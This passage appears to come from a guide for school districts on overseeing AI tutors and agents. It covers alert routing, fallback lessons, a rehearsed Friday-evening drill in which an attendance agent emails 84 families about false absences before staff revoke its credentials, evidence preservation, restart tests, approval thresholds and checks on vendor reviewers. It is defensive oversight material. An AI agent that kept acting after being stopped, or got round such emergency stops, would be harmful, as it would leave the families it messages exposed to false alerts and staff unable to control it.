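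Sorting alerts by severity may help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors complied with 29 per cent of the warnings at the hospital that displayed them by severity, and with 10 per cent at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent. But the first hospital's system used "hard stops" for those warnings, so the 100 per cent partly reflects the system blocking doctors rather than doctors choosing to comply. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

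Labelling a warning as severe isn't enough to make staff act on it. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at another hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 warnings marked "very severe". One combination of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. If one harmless essay topic causes half of a school's urgent alerts, the school should start by getting the vendor to fix the rule that flags it.

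Alerts also go to the wrong people. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder about admitting patients that also appeared when outpatient staff opened a record. It also describes an alert about patients at risk of suicide that nurses could not act on from within the alert. A school's alert should go to a named person, show the message that caused it and include the number to call. If that person does not accept it within 15 minutes, it should go to a deputy. The district can test this by sending a fictional alert on a Saturday.

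### When the chat goes dark

A teacher will hesitate to stop the tutor if 28 students will then have nothing to do. Each lesson that depends on the tutor needs a fallback, such as a printed page of fraction problems or an exercise in which students explain their method to a partner. Preparing one takes perhaps ten minutes, which adds up over a year, so departments should share the fallbacks.

Students should see on the screen that the school has turned off the chat and where to find the other activity. The screen should also show how to reach a counsellor, because a student may have been describing a problem at home when the chat stopped. A printed page won't work for a student who relies on the tutor to read texts aloud, so the school has to arrange another reader or a different program in advance.

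### A Friday evening drill

Suppose a school uses an agent to email families whose children missed afternoon lessons. It normally sends about eight emails an evening. One Friday, the attendance register fails to synchronise, and the agent treats 300 blank entries as absences. The district can rehearse this failure with 300 test addresses. It should do so on a Friday evening rather than a Wednesday morning, so that the technician is away from his desk, as he would be in the real failure.

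| Time | What happens | Emails delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30 | The agent hands 300 emails to the district's mail server, which delivers four a minute | 0 |
| 18:38 | A parent calls the number at the foot of the email | 32 |
| 18:43 | The deputy head on call finds the child marked present in the teacher's own register and decides to stop the agent | 52 |
| 18:45 | She turns off "Messages to families" | 60 |
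| 18:49 | The technician, working from home, sees that emails are still going out | 76 |
| 18:51 | He revokes the agent's credentials and holds the emails still waiting on the server | 84 |
| 18:56 | No email has left for five minutes, and a test message from the agent fails | 84 |

The shutdown took 13 minutes from the decision, just within the target. The deputy head's switch worked, but it stopped only new emails. Perez warns that after an agent is stopped at one point, instructions it has already issued may still take effect elsewhere. A district that had tested the switch by checking only the agent would have missed the emails waiting on the mail server.

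Next, before any rollback, the staff preserve the evidence. They start with the list of recipients, which they also need for the correction. They then copy the 216 undelivered emails, the mail server's log, the agent's record and the register with its blank entries. They also ask the vendor to suspend deletion.

The teachers' registers show that eight of the 300 students really were absent, including three from the 84 families that were emailed. If staff told all 84 families that the email was wrong, they would be telling three of them that a missing child had been in school. At 19:08, staff start calling the families of all eight absent students. At 19:15, they text the other 81 families that received the email, using a system that the agent does not use.

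The technician then deletes the undelivered emails from the server, keeping the copies as evidence. Otherwise, whoever lifts the hold on Monday morning will send all 216, of which 211 are false.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that school districts notify affected families and the state education department within a set time after a serious incident, such as 48 to 72 hours. Its examples of serious incidents include widespread false alerts about students. If the incident happens at 18:30 on Friday, a 48-hour deadline falls on Sunday evening, so somebody has to write the report over the weekend. The proposal also calls for districts to analyze the cause with the vendor, plan a correction and publish a summary.

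The school needs its own rule for restarting the agent. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from five jurisdictions, and none gave a complete account of what to preserve after a stop or when a system may run again. The vendor should first rerun the agent on Friday's blank register, with a stand-in for the mail server. The agent should write no emails to families and should alert the office. The vendor should then try a normal register with eight absences, which should produce eight emails. Without this test, a repair that stopped the agent from ever emailing families would pass.

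Until two people approve the restart, office staff call the families of absent students themselves. Then, for a week, the agent drafts the emails and the office sends them. Approving every email for the rest of the year would be a mistake, because people who see the same request every day stop reading it. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify this "approval fatigue" as a weakness. They also describe a Singaporean government framework that calls for human approval in narrower circumstances, including irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Three hundred absence emails instead of eight is unusual. If the agent had needed approval to send more than 20 emails in an evening, at most 20 families would have received one, instead of 84.

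### Districts without a specialist

A district with 600 students may have one technician, who also repairs classroom equipment. Under California IT in Education's checklist, such districts do not need a formal incident response programme, but staff should know whom to contact and how to report a concern. For this to work outside working hours, the district would also need a deputy for the contact and an emergency stop that both of them have used at least once.

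A small school district could share on-call duty outside school hours with its neighbours. With a 40-hour school week, somebody would have to be on call for the other 128 hours. If 16 small districts formed a rota, each would have to provide one person for about three weeks a year. That person should be able to stop the AI tutor in all 16 districts but not read conversations there, so that anyone who stole the login could interrupt lessons but not read thousands of children's messages.

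The districts could also buy the tutor under one contract and run the acceptance tests together. A vendor may be more willing to listen to 16 districts with 9,600 students in total than to one district with 600. The test results apply only to districts that use the same edition of the tutor with similar settings, so each district should still spend half an hour checking its own emergency stop.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states do more of this work. States would train purchasing staff, provide templates and, if they chose, publish a list of approved vendors. A district could still buy from a vendor not on the list, but would have to complete a full review itself. Universities and regional education agencies could help. The Federation gives no results from a state that has tried these recommendations for AI. A district may also treat a vendor's place on an approved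 list as a reason not to test anything.

Some vendors may offer to review the conversations themselves. Their staff know the product, can see the system prompt and may recognise a fault they have seen in another district. But their employer could lose the contract over any serious fault they report, so a reviewer who is unsure whether an answer was harmful has a reason to decide that it wasn't. The Federation's purchasing checklist includes questions about who tested a product and whether they have a financial interest in its sale. The same questions apply to whoever reviews the product afterwards. Vendor review also means that more strangers read what children write.

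A district with no other option can still check the vendor's work. Each term, it could use ordinary-looking test accounts to plant ten conversations with known faults among those the vendor reviews. If the vendor reports nine of them, its reviewers are probably paying attention. If it reports four, the district should ask a neighbouring district or a university to read a sample of the other conversations.
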